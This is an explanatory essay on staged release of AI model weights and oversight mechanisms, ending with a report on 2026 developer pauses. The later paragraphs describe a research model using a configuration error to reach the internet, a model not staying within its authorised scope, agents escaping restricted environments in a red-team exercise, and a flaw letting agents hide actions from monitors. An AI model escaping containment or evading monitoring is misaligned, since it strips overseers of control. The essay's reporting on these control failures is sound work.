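A developer can't publish weights on a small scale, since one recipient can pass them to everyone, but it can first offer the model from its own servers. Suppose that over five years a safe model would yield 10 units of benefit a year if the weights were public and 7 if the developer hosted it. A harmful model would cause 40 units of damage a year, and one year of use would reveal the harm. Hosting the model for the first year before deciding whether to publish the weights loses 3 units if the model is safe and prevents 160 units of damage if it is harmful, so hosting first is better if the chance of harm is above about 1.8%. That threshold rises to about 3.6% if other open models would cause half of the damage anyway, and hosting first has no benefit if they would cause all of it.

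During the trial, people should keep the older system working. A hospital, for example, could hold regular drills in which staff work without AI. Before a developer releases a model's weights, maintainers of important software need time to fix the flaws the model can find. Published weights can also help keep older systems available, because a hospital with its own copy of an older model can go back to it if a company withdraws a newer one.

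The company should then need approval from a named outside body before it publishes the weights, because an order to stop would achieve nothing once people had copied them. The body's members would need access to the test results and enough independence to refuse a popular product.

Finally, decisions could have expiry dates. Permission to host a model could end after a year unless the same body renewed it. Permission to publish weights can't usefully expire, so the date should apply to a refusal instead. A model that is too dangerous to release in 2026 might add little danger in 2028, if defences have improved and stronger models are already public. A review on a fixed date would give the developer another hearing without making release automatic.

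### How voluntary limits fared in 2026

Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a pause least likely in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. The company still stopped some work without the pledge. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By November, Amodei was asking for laws to manage the pace of development.

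OpenAI paused training twice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepared its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

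The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October, it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models, without releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no route existed.

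The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published findings on 22 October from a pilot review earlier that year. They had discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

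Both the pause and the shelved release came while OpenAI could still change course, and the company accepted a commercial loss each time. The restart was less reassuring because OpenAI had said beforehand only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when it had reached that point. Eleven days may be long enough to repair software but is probably too short to show whether a model will stay within its limits when it finds the next flaw.

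By the end of November, OpenAI was asking every frontier laboratory to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gave up human control. Unless someone outside a company can enforce such a commitment, the company can withdraw it as easily as Anthropic withdrew its pledge.
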